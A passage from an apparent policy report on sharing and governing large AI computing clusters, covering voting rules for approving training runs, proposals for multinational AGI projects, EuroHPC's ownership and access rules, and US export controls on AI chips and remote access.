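| All five | 59% | 0.2% |
| Four of five | 92% | 3% |
| Three of five | 99% | 16% |
| Lead authority alone | 90% | 30% |

A lead authority does worse than a three-of-five rule on both counts, because nobody corrects its mistakes. Its advantages are that it acts faster and people know where to complain.

Choosing among the other rules requires a view on how bad a harmful run would be. With 100 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, moving from unanimity to four of five allows 33 more harmless runs and about 0.3 more harmful ones. This is worthwhile unless the harm from one harmful run outweighs the benefit of about 116 harmless ones. Moving from four of five to three of five allows only 7 more harmless runs and 1.3 more harmful ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from one harmful run is less than the benefit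 of 5 or 6 harmless ones. Four of five is therefore the best of the three rules across the wide range between these thresholds. Unanimity makes sense for a class in which one mistake could be catastrophic, and three of five for a class in which mistakes do little harm.

Real governments don't decide independently. All five would probably read the same safety plan, written by the developer, so an error in it would mislead all of them. H may follow S because it needs S's next shipment of chips. Allies vote together and trade favours.

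A crude model of this has all five copy one government's opinion half the time and decide independently the other half. Unanimity would then approve 15% of harmful requests, over 60 times as many as before, and three of five would approve 23%. For harmless requests, the rates would be 75% and 95%. If the five always copied each other, every rule would give the same result as a single lead, approving 90% of harmless requests and 30% of harmful ones. Much of unanimity's apparent safety thus comes from assuming independence, and the parties could gain more by giving each government its own experts and its own access to the evidence than by requiring another government's approval.

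Rivalry has the opposite effect. If B refused whatever A approved, no run would ever receive joint consent. The probabilities also depend on the rule. A government that can be outvoted may not bother to read the file, while one that knows its refusal is decisive may refuse a harmless run to extract a concession.

### Four proposals for joint projects

Several authors have proposed that states develop advanced AI together. Most of them propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the research organisation Forethought defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The projects they propose would need many large clusters, and each would need rules for who votes, who hosts the machines and who may start a large training run.

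Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed proposal, modelled on Intelsat, though its author calls it work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for all countries in good standing, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would not get votes.

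Most decisions need a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition means Washington must persuade at least five of its eight partners. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that draft, Washington could get the 15 percentage points it lacks from later investors, without the support of any other founder.

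Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take the example cluster about 600 days. The draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include approving a training run. Read literally, the treaty lets the American majority approve large runs by itself, while its partners get a real say only when the project wants to deploy the result.

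Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and private companies, comparable to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. He considers deciding by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted partly by funding, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the US government to reject all three because they risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it would more likely make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners, who could raise concerns ("voice") or leave ("exit"). The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Across six qualities taken together, including legitimacy and safety, he ranks this partnership above private and national projects, but he ranks it last on feasibility.

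*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that excludes both the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to compete alone. The partnership would work from a few core facilities in member states and use as little foreign-owned computing as possible. Member governments would oversee appointed leaders, who would be free to run operations. The memo warns against slow consensus but leaves the founders to choose a voting rule and decide who approves training runs. Leaving these choices open is understandable in a document meant to recruit founders, but it postpones the questions they are most likely to disagree on.

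Bostrom's model gives the votes to shareholders. One or more companies would develop AGI, and governments, funds and individuals anywhere could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Shares could come in classes with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share, which separates profit from control. Bostrom offers these figures only as an illustration, but under them an investor with 1% of the shares, all in the top class, would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held the lowest class. Management would plan the training runs, and the host government could block them.

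| Proposal | Who votes | Who hosts the machines | Who decides on large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | States, by equity, with 52% for the US | Half in the US, half in other founding states | The project, apparently by simple majority |
| Belfield | Nobody, as the US decides after consulting | The US | The US government |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to the founders | A few member states | Left to the founders |
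| Bostrom | Shareholders, by class of share | The company's home state, with some sites abroad | The company, unless the host government blocks it |

Three of the four proposals leave one government able to start or stop the largest runs. Their main justification is that the United States would otherwise go ahead alone. Forethought acknowledges that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any international control. Bostrom makes a similar comparison with nationalisation by the United States, which he says would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership.

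### A dominant host that breaks the agreement

Suppose a host country lets its partners help pay for the machines, waits until the model is finished, and then sends in guards and changes the passwords. The partners still have their votes, but no one at the data centre acts on them. They could sue, but probably in the host's own courts, under laws that its legislature can amend. Forethought worries that the United States might do this by taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

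The proposed response is to give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and distribute the parts among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. The author suspects that Washington might refuse the switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

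Bostrom would avoid giving any single foreign state the power to shut down the machines. Several countries would each hold a key and regularly send a signed message, and the machines would stop if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines. A missing message counts as a vote to stop, whereas in NATO silence counts as consent. A cable failure or cyberattack could therefore stop a project that every partner wanted to continue. Whether hardware that needs several approvals can resist someone with physical access is a matter of enforcement.

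Switches and keys let the partners stop the computing, but this helps only if they act in time. A host that plans a seizure will try to disable the switches first. Encryption protects a stored copy of a model, but the machines must decrypt the model to run it, so a host that seized the machines while the model was in use might not need its partners' parts of the key.

Spreading the sites across states is a stronger defence because it doesn't depend on equipment inside the host's territory. Bostrom argues that a host has less reason to attempt a seizure if it knows it would miss important assets abroad, and as a last resort the other states could seize the assets on their own soil. This protection is limited because the host can continue with the machines it keeps. If two equal halves of a project together finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, a host with only its own half can finish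 the same run in 120 days, and it may accept a two-month delay in exchange for sole control. The United States could lose even less time, since it controls about 75% of the world's AI computing on the estimate that Abecassis and colleagues use, and could move other machines to the project.

Dispersing the machines also has drawbacks when nobody breaks the agreement. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. At that rate a 60-day run would last 102 to 138 days, although the slowdown might be larger or smaller for a large model on better connections. He adds that several sites are harder to monitor and to secure against theft, and he prefers to concentrate the machines in the United States.

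The partners Belfield describes would have to rely on their ability to leave. They have some leverage, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making equipment, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have other parts of the supply chain. They could withhold these from an American project or start one of their own. Belfield calls that second-best, and doubts that the East Asian allies could do without American protection against China.

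Bostrom relies more on politics within the host state. Wealthy and influential Americans who own shares in the company have a reason to defend its property rights against their own government. Their opposition would probably deter a seizure that hurt all shareholders alike. But a government that compensated its own citizens and expropriated only foreigners would face much less opposition at home, so Bostrom also wants the host to promise never to force foreign shareholders to sell.

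A project without a dominant member avoids the worst of the problem. The bridge powers in the Oxford memo are closer to equal, so a state that seized a core facility would face partners with comparable resources, though it might still keep the most recent model. The partnership would also depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so the United States, which would be outside the agreement, could slow the project without breaking any promise to its members.

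All these defences are strongest while the host still needs something from its partners. Belfield's plan makes some use of this by building one generation of machines at a time, with a new funding decision every one to two years. Partners who distrusted the host could refuse to pay for the next cluster. That threat would mean little to a host that believed its existing model was powerful enough that it no longer needed them.

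## How shared public computing divides ownership and use

The partners in Belfield's plan would pay for machines in another country and trust the host to keep its word. European governments already do something similar for science through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), where they jointly pay for supercomputers that each stand in one country and serve users in many. A joint undertaking is a body the European Union sets up to run a shared programme, and it can own property and go to court. EuroHPC was set up in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. Its current rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which the Council amended in 2024 and 2026.

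EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states and some industry associations. States outside the EU can participate if they have joined one of its research or digital funding programmes. They can help pay for a machine, but only an EU member state can house one.

### Who owns the machines and who runs them

EuroHPC buys its most powerful machines and is their sole owner. Union money covers up to half of the purchase price and half of the operating costs. The host state pays the rest, alone or with other states that want a share. EuroHPC then entrusts the machine to a hosting entity, an organisation in the host state with the facilities to house and operate it. Other types of machine have different owners:

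| Type of machine | Owner | Most that the Union pays | Most time the Union gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (at least 10¹⁸ operations a second) or quantum | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and operating costs | 50% |
| AI-optimised, since 2024 | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and operating costs | 50% |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC and participating states | 35% of purchase and operating costs | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners | 35% of the purchase cost | 35% |
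| AI gigafactory, since 2026 | A consortium, with EuroHPC owning at most the part it paid for | 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment | 17% |

In the first two rows, the owner of the whole machine controls no more than half of its computing time. As owner, EuroHPC can decide whether to sell or scrap the machine, but the right to use it depends on who paid.

Before EuroHPC buys a machine, it signs a hosting agreement with the hosting entity. The agreement sets the quality of service, the conditions of access to the Union's share and the method of counting hours. By 31 January each year, the hosting entity must give EuroHPC's Governing Board an audit report and data on the previous year's use. These records could show that a host had favoured its own researchers, but the Board might not receive them until 13 months after it happened.

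EU law governs the agreement, supplemented by the host state's law. Disputes go to the EU's Court of Justice rather than the host state's courts.

A state that already houses a high-end or mid-range machine must wait at least five years after being selected as a host before it can compete for a next-generation machine. The Council wanted this rule to spread the machines fairly across the Union. The rule also makes hosts depend on each other, because a state that mistreated foreign users at its own site could expect its researchers to be treated the same way at other states' sites.

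The separation can be temporary. Starting five years after a high-end machine passes its acceptance test, the Governing Board may transfer ownership to the hosting entity, which pays for the machine's remaining value. By then, newer machines will have made the older one much less attractive.

### Who may use the hours

The Union's share of a machine's time is proportional to its share of the cost. The remaining hours go to the host state, or to the group of states that paid with it, and those states divide the hours among themselves. If another state joins the group later, the Union's share stays the same.

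EuroHPC's Governing Board, where the Union and the participating states have seats, sets the rules for using the Union's computing time. EuroHPC invites proposals, and independent experts review them. The regulation gives the hosting entity no part in choosing these projects. The time is free for public bodies, for companies doing EU-funded research and, where appropriate, for small companies working on their own innovations. Most of these users must share what they learn under open-science rules.

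Companies can also buy time for commercial work at market prices, but such work may not exceed 20% of the Union's hours on any machine. Where the Union has half of a machine's time, the limit is 10% of the machine's total hours. On a machine as large as the example cluster, that would be 42 million accelerator-hours a year, equivalent to 4,800 accelerators running nonstop. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million at the efficiency assumed earlier, so a company could not buy enough of the Union's time in a year for one such run.

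The 20% limit does not apply to the states' hours. Unless the machine is industrial-grade, a looser rule requires the whole machine to be used primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector work and innovation by small companies.

On machines acquired after 2020, the Union's computing time is for users who reside, are established or are located in a member state or an associated country. The Governing Board can admit users from elsewhere if there is good reason and it serves the Union's interests. As written, the location test depends on where users are, not on who owns them, so it would let the European subsidiary of an American company apply.

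In 2021 the Council of the European Union also required the use of the machines to "focus on civilian applications". Under an exception in place from the start, EuroHPC's executive director must grant the Union direct access if it asks for it in an emergency, or for a purpose it considers essential to its security and defence. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, no longer contains the words about civilian applications. The main uses are still research, public services and small companies' innovation, so the change does not turn the machines over to the military. But a defence ministry could now seek access without invoking the exception, by arguing that its work is an ordinary public-sector application.

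### AI factories

EuroHPC's first rules were written for scientific computing, where most users need a machine for a limited project. AI companies wanted the same machines to train models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) therefore created "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with a data centre, technical support and training. An existing hosting entity can apply to become one if it shows that its machine has enough capacity to train large general-purpose models.

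Ownership and time are divided the same way for AI-optimised machines as for high-end machines, but the class of use changed. AI-optimised machines are primarily for developing and testing large AI models and for related science. The Governing Board must reserve access for start-ups and other small companies. Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that are in line with Union values are eligible.

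This last condition is a purpose class, so it depends largely on how applicants describe their work. Reviewers can reject an openly objectionable proposal, but they will find it harder to notice if an approved project later trains a different model. The annual report on hours would not necessarily reveal the switch.

### Gigafactories and private owners

According to the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), even the most advanced AI factories would mainly be able to develop middle-range models. The next generation of frontier models was expected to need at least three to four times as many top processors as the most powerful AI factory had. The amendment therefore provides for "AI gigafactories" large enough to develop and run very large models. It took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

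Public money will pay for a much smaller part of a gigafactory. The Union contributes up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match that contribution. A consortium, which can include private companies and technology suppliers, pays for everything else, including all operating costs. The company or body that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the Union and be controlled by people or organisations established there.

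If the example cluster were a gigafactory and the states only matched the Union's 17%, the Union and the states would each have 71 million accelerator-hours a year and the consortium would have 278 million. The Union's hours would be enough for one training run of 10²⁶ operations a year, with about 2 million left over.

The public side gets more computing time for its money at a gigafactory than at older machines, because a gigafactory's hours are divided by capital cost alone. Suppose the computing equipment costs €4 billion and running it costs another €1 billion. The Union pays €680 million, which is 17% of the equipment cost, and receives 17% of the time. At a high-end machine, it would receive only 13.6%, its share of the total cost. The consortium accepts the gigafactory terms in exchange for the subsidy and the right to sell most of the hours.

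EuroHPC can own the part of the equipment it paid for, or it can own nothing and commit to buying computing hours worth the same amount. Both arrangements last for at least five years. Under the second, EuroHPC, a public body, decides who uses hours on machines in which it owns no share. It can offer them free to researchers, small companies or the developers of open frontier models, whom it would choose through a Union-wide competition. If the consortium goes bankrupt, EuroHPC is in a weaker position than an owner would be, because a buyer of future hours may have only a claim for money rather than a claim to particular machines.

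The consortium manages the site, but it needs prior approval for some decisions from a body made up of the Commission and the states that provided funding:

- access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the Union's interests or security
- major changes to the gigafactory's finances, ownership or control, including the relocation of critical assets outside the Union
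- a significant change in its strategic purpose

Public funders that pay for about a third of the computing equipment can reserve vetoes over its relocation and over foreign access to it.

Only a few matters need the public body's approval, however. A European company could use the consortium's computing hours for a training run of any size without asking the public body, as long as the run did not change the gigafactory's purpose. The AI Act would still place duties on the developer of a large model, but the site's approval rules depend on the user's nationality and not on the size of the job. That is sensible for governments worried about dependence on foreigners, but less suitable for those worried about what a model can do, whoever trains it.

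### Two layers of permission

EuroHPC separates the right to a share of a machine from the right to run a particular job. The hosting agreement secures the Union's share, and EuroHPC decides through its own procedures which researchers may use it. Scientific computing grids, which link machines at many research centres, make the same separation in software. On the grid that serves the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, national centres pledge capacity and the collaborations running the experiments decide whose jobs come first. Engineers call such a group a "virtual organisation" because its members work for different institutions and share only the project.

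The example cluster could use this method. Suppose medical researchers from A and B form a virtual organisation:

1. The operator admits the organisation and grants it a share, say 5% of the cluster, or 21 million accelerator-hours a year.
2. The organisation decides who its members are and what each may do. A senior researcher may start large jobs, while a student may run only short tests.
3. It gives each member a digital credential that lists these rights and carries the organisation's cryptographic signature.
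4. A member sends a job to the cluster with the credential. The operator's software checks the signature and charges the hours to the organisation's share.
5. If the members ask for more than the share allows, the organisation's priorities decide which jobs run first.
6. The operator can still refuse. It may block one member whose credential a thief has copied, or suspend the whole organisation.

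The operator doesn't need to judge the research or keep a separate account for every scientist, so the method is practical for thousands of users. The operator can still stop work on the system. The organisation decides how its share is used, but it cannot enlarge that share or overrule the operator's refusal.

This works only if the organisation chooses its members carefully. If it admits someone who works for a weapons programme, the operator sees a valid credential and a job with a harmless-sounding name. The operator should therefore be able to trace each job to a person, even if it normally deals only with the organisation.

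An operator's right to refuse projects also needs limits, since an operator that could refuse for any reason would in effect be choosing the projects itself. EuroHPC's hosting entities must provide access while keeping the machine secure and protecting personal data and trade secrets. These duties give a host an argument for blocking a dangerous program, but not for rejecting a project because the host dislikes the research.

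### Sharing the example cluster by contribution

The example cluster's 48,000 accelerators would provide about 420 million accelerator-hours in a year of 8,760 hours if they ran without stopping. Suppose A's government pays 40% of the total cost, B's 35% and H's 25%. The company from O keeps its title to the machines but takes no hours. It resembles EuroHPC as the owner of a high-end machine, except that EuroHPC also manages the Union's share.

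A receives 168 million hours, B 147 million and H 105 million. H has the smallest share, although the machines are on its territory.

These totals don't determine how many accelerators a party may use at once. A's share is equivalent to 19,200 accelerators working all year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 151 days on that many accelerators and 60 days on the whole cluster. Either way it would use 69 million accelerator-hours, but B and H would have to wait two months if it occupied the whole cluster. An agreement on annual shares therefore also needs to limit how much of the cluster one party can occupy, and for how long.

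The split changes again if a party leaves hours unused or someone claims the machines for an emergency. The table shows some possible results, in millions of accelerator-hours:

| Case | A | B | H | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses its share | 168 | 147 | 105 | 0 |
| B leaves 40% of its share unused, and A and H take it in proportion to their shares | 204 | 88 | 128 | 0 |
| An emergency takes half of the cluster for 60 days, and all three lose in proportion | 154 | 135 | 96 | 35 |
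| The same emergency, charged only to A | 134 | 147 | 105 | 35 |

In the second row, B has given up 59 million hours, worth between $280 million and $590 million at the two rental prices used earlier. B might ask to carry them over to the next year, but a cluster can't store hours, so B would be taking them from the others. It would have a claim to 206 million hours the following year, leaving 214 million for A and H, whose shares add up to 273 million. If unused hours simply expired, B would have a reason to run pointless jobs in December, either to keep others from using hours it had paid for or to justify its budget.

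Under the 2026 amendment, a state can give spare computing hours to EuroHPC, which must use them mainly for research and innovation by start-ups and other small companies. The hours become part of the Union's share of computing time, so the state loses the right to choose which projects use them. The state gets no credit towards its financial contribution. It therefore has little reason to give up hours it might need later, although it may still do so out of generosity or under political pressure.

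Emergency claims are harder to limit. The regulation does not cap the direct access that the Union can request or require the Union to repay the hours, and it leaves such conditions to the Governing Board. The provision's place in an article about the Union's share suggests that the Union's own hours should cover the claim, but its wording refers to the supercomputers as a whole. In the last two rows of the table, A, the party in the Union's position, loses 35 million hours of ordinary work if it must cover its own emergency, but only 14 million if the others share the loss.

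Even when all the hours are charged to A, the others face some delay. Half of the cluster is 24,000 accelerators, but A's share at any moment is only 19,200. B and H would have to lend A the other 4,800 for 60 days and recover about 7 million accelerator-hours later in the year.

A host with the right to declare emergencies could gradually undo the agreement. Suppose the host, H, can take half of the cluster whenever it declares an emergency, and all three parties then divide the remaining hours as usual. After 95 days of emergency in a year, H would have used as much computing as A, which paid 40% of the cost. A workable agreement would have to name who can declare an emergency, cap the hours and require the host to compensate the other parties, perhaps with an exception for disasters that affect everyone.

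### How much the European example proves

EuroHPC shows that states can agree to pay for machines on another state's territory and leave part of their use to a common body. They have also kept extending the agreement. The 2026 amendment raised the Union's maximum contribution from about €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, on condition that the participating states at least matched it. Governments would be unlikely to accept these terms if hosts regularly kept the machines for themselves. The regulations set out what the parties promised, but they are much weaker evidence of how well each site has kept those promises.

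The conditions for sharing are also favourable. The host is always an EU member state, so it is bound by EU law and its partners can take it to court. It also benefits from machines hosted elsewhere. The projects are mostly civilian research, and many users must share their results. A host that seized a supercomputer would gain little, because the findings would be published anyway, and it would lose the trust of governments it negotiates with on other matters.

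State H in the example may have none of these reasons to cooperate. It might share no court with A and B and have no researchers who depend on A's or B's machines. The cluster's most valuable result could be a secret model that would help one state's armed forces. EuroHPC's contribution rule would still give A a clear claim to 168 million hours, but the rule would not restore those hours if H closed the site.

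The defence exception is the part of the European system closest to this problem, and it favours the Union over other users. It exists to let a friendly authority obtain computing quickly. It does not protect a foreign tenant whose work the host considers a threat, and the success of shared civilian supercomputers is not evidence that such a tenant would be safe.

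## Conditions that a supplier state attaches to chips

The United States claims a say over AI clusters that it neither hosts nor pays for, because its export law covers the chips. This differs from EuroHPC, which has a say in how people use a supercomputer because it helped pay for the machine.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but American law applies to the chips through "foreign direct product" rules. These rules cover goods that a foreign factory makes with American software, technology or essential equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. A chip covered by the rule for AI hardware remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

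The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. It has no right to send inspectors into a data hall in H without H's permission. But it can refuse the next shipment, so a buyer who needs that shipment may accept conditions on the chips it already has.

### An export licence step by step

Suppose S applies the American rules in force in December 2026, and a chip company in S wants to ship 48,000 accelerators to the owner of the example cluster. The company has to work through seven points:

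1. Item: BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the example accelerators perform their 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, far above the level at which controls begin. The whole cluster has 768 million.
2. Destination: about 40 countries already needed a licence before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS has since added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.
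3. End user: a company needs a licence anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all in this group, called "restricted countries" below.
4. End use: the exporter must find out whether the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies from restricted countries. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows the answer is yes.
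5. Re-export: sending the chips on to another country, or transferring them to someone else inside H, can require a new licence.
6. Reporting: American companies don't need a licence for the five added countries, but their suppliers must report each month who received the chips, where they went, how many there were and what their TPP was.
7. Penalty: anyone who breaks the rules risks prosecution in the United States, but a foreign data centre may worry more about losing future supply.

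BIS then grants or refuses the licence. Under the 2023 rules, officials presumed approval for about half of the licence countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and presumed refusal for the other half, the restricted countries (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). For the five countries added in 2026, officials decide case by case and consider how well the host enforces its own export controls.

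Losing future supply is a serious penalty, but it takes effect slowly. Suppose the owner normally replaces a fifth of its accelerators each year, and S stops all deliveries. After a year the cluster has 38,400 working chips, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 75 days instead of 60. After two years it takes 100 days. A tenant who had already started a two-month run would finish before the penalty had any effect. The owner would be harmed later, when its rivals had newer chips than it did.

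### From country quotas to individual deals

In October 2024 BIS offered data centres a way to get approval in advance. An operator could become a "validated end user" after BIS reviewed its security and customers, and both the operator and the host government had to give assurances, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024).

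Three months later, in its last week, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required licences worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Most other countries received a quota, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS could double the quota for a government that made security commitments. At 16,000 TPP per chip, the basic quota comes to about 49,000 accelerators, so the example cluster alone would have used 97% of H's three-year allowance. Large data-centre companies could apply to build in many countries under a single authorisation, but they had to limit the share of their computing in each region.

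The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but BIS left the text in the regulations for another year and a half, which confused exporters. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in a restricted country, even at a site elsewhere. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement to a different section, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that it still applied. The guidance also let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

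On the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, BIS also published a policy statement on training AI models. BIS warned that an exporter might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the company would train a model for a customer from a restricted country, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This was a condition on use in the strict sense, but few exporters would ever know the eventual purpose of a model trained for their customer's customer.

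Washington then negotiated with individual buyers. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes a May 2025 agreement with the UAE that envisioned 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department took a smaller first step and approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for each of two companies, HUMAIN and Abu Dhabi's G42, an AI company. The approvals were conditional on security and reporting requirements, with BIS monitoring compliance. The announcement described these requirements only in general terms, so outsiders could not tell whether they restricted particular workloads.

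A July 2026 rule gave the UAE better terms. It still requires a licence for AI chips but exempts the Emirati government, eight large American companies and other companies that BIS approves. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to remain approved. If they became American, Washington could give them orders because of their nationality and would rely less on conditions attached to chips. Core42 provides the infrastructure for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, so that cloud would then depend partly on a company that a foreign state could give orders to.

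Even China can buy some American AI chips. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy on H200-class chips, an older Nvidia design, and set conditions for approval. According to BIS's summary (2026), the sale must not divert factory capacity from American customers, the recipient must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance. Only the security condition concerns what the buyer does after delivery.

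### Using a chip without moving it

Moving a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai is an export, but when an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a chip in Indonesia, nothing that export law traditionally regulates crosses a border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view of cloud computing for nearly twenty years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's former advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

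Chinese companies have gained access to chips by renting servers abroad. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia this way. The contract was worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer, so the rental determined where the chips went.

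BIS tried to close the gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to ship AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The threshold also equals 750 of the example accelerators, or 1.6% of the cluster.

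That limit is low enough for the rule to cover many ordinary services as well as the training of the most advanced models. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 accelerators working without a break would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A customer cannot avoid the rule by renting 600 chips at each of two sites if the sites work as a single pool, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. The rule also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a company from an unrestricted country that rents the machines and trains a model for a Chinese firm.

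BIS reaches chips that are already abroad by defining "transfer" more broadly than usual. Export law regulates the transfer of an item within a foreign country, which normally means that the item passes to someone else. According to WilmerHale, BIS now treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack and has the same owner. Suppose the example cluster's operator closes a weather service's account and reassigns its 1,000 accelerators to a Chinese company. Under S's law, the operator has transferred the chips and needed a licence to do so. The rule applies regardless of the operator's nationality, so Together AI would also have to check its customers at the HUMAIN site.

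The definition fits less well when a data centre carries on as before. One that already served Chinese companies before the rule has until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a data centre would break by continuing without a licence. BIS can still threaten to withhold future chips, which may be enough to make an operator comply if it plans to expand, but an operator that has all the chips it wants has more reason to challenge the requirement in court.

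According to Holland & Knight, BIS also maintains that part of the new restriction is old, because exporters have always needed a licence to supply chips "for" a Chinese company, including one that rents more than half of a data centre's computing. BIS advised those who had broken this requirement to report themselves. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Half of the example cluster is 24,000 accelerators, 32 times the new limit, so a buyer could meet Nvidia's condition and still break the BIS rule.

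The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis by adding remote access to American export law, which now covers exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself and punish violations without having to show that a chip had been transferred. BIS advocated the bill, which suggests that it doubted it already had this power, and a company challenging the November rule could cite that support in court.

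The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). A Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but NDTV Profit reported that the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even under the act, BIS would still depend on the operator to learn who is using a machine in Jakarta.

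### Conditions on location, users and uses

A licence can restrict where the chips go, who uses them or what they are used for. Checking each kind of condition requires different evidence.

| Condition on | Example | Main evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A licence to send chips to Malaysia | Customs records and visits to the site | Who uses the chips from abroad |
| Users | The 12 million TPP limit for companies from restricted countries | Ownership records, contracts and billing | Front companies, and harmful work by permitted users |
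| Uses | The ban on supporting military intelligence | What the tenant declares and what others find out | A false declaration, or a purpose that changes later |

Whether the November rule applies depends mostly on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, although BIS calls it an "end-use control". It would cover a Chinese hospital group that rented 1,000 accelerators to study tumours, but the rule would not require a licence for an American developer to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on the same machines. Cold War licences for supercomputers came closer to setting conditions on how the machines were used.

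The November rule makes one exception based on use. A data centre may serve restricted customers above the limit if it provides the computing only for "commercial recommender systems" and if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products and content. It is hard to check that the computing is used for nothing else. A video company could run its recommendations by day and train a text-generating model at night, and the supplier would learn of it only if the operator examined the workloads or an employee reported it.

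Supplier states have good reason to prefer conditions on who uses the chips over conditions on how they are used. A parent company's headquarters is usually on public record and rarely changes, while a workload can change every hour. But a supplier that makes this choice places very few limits on how most of its customers may use the chips.

### Nuclear material that carries obligations

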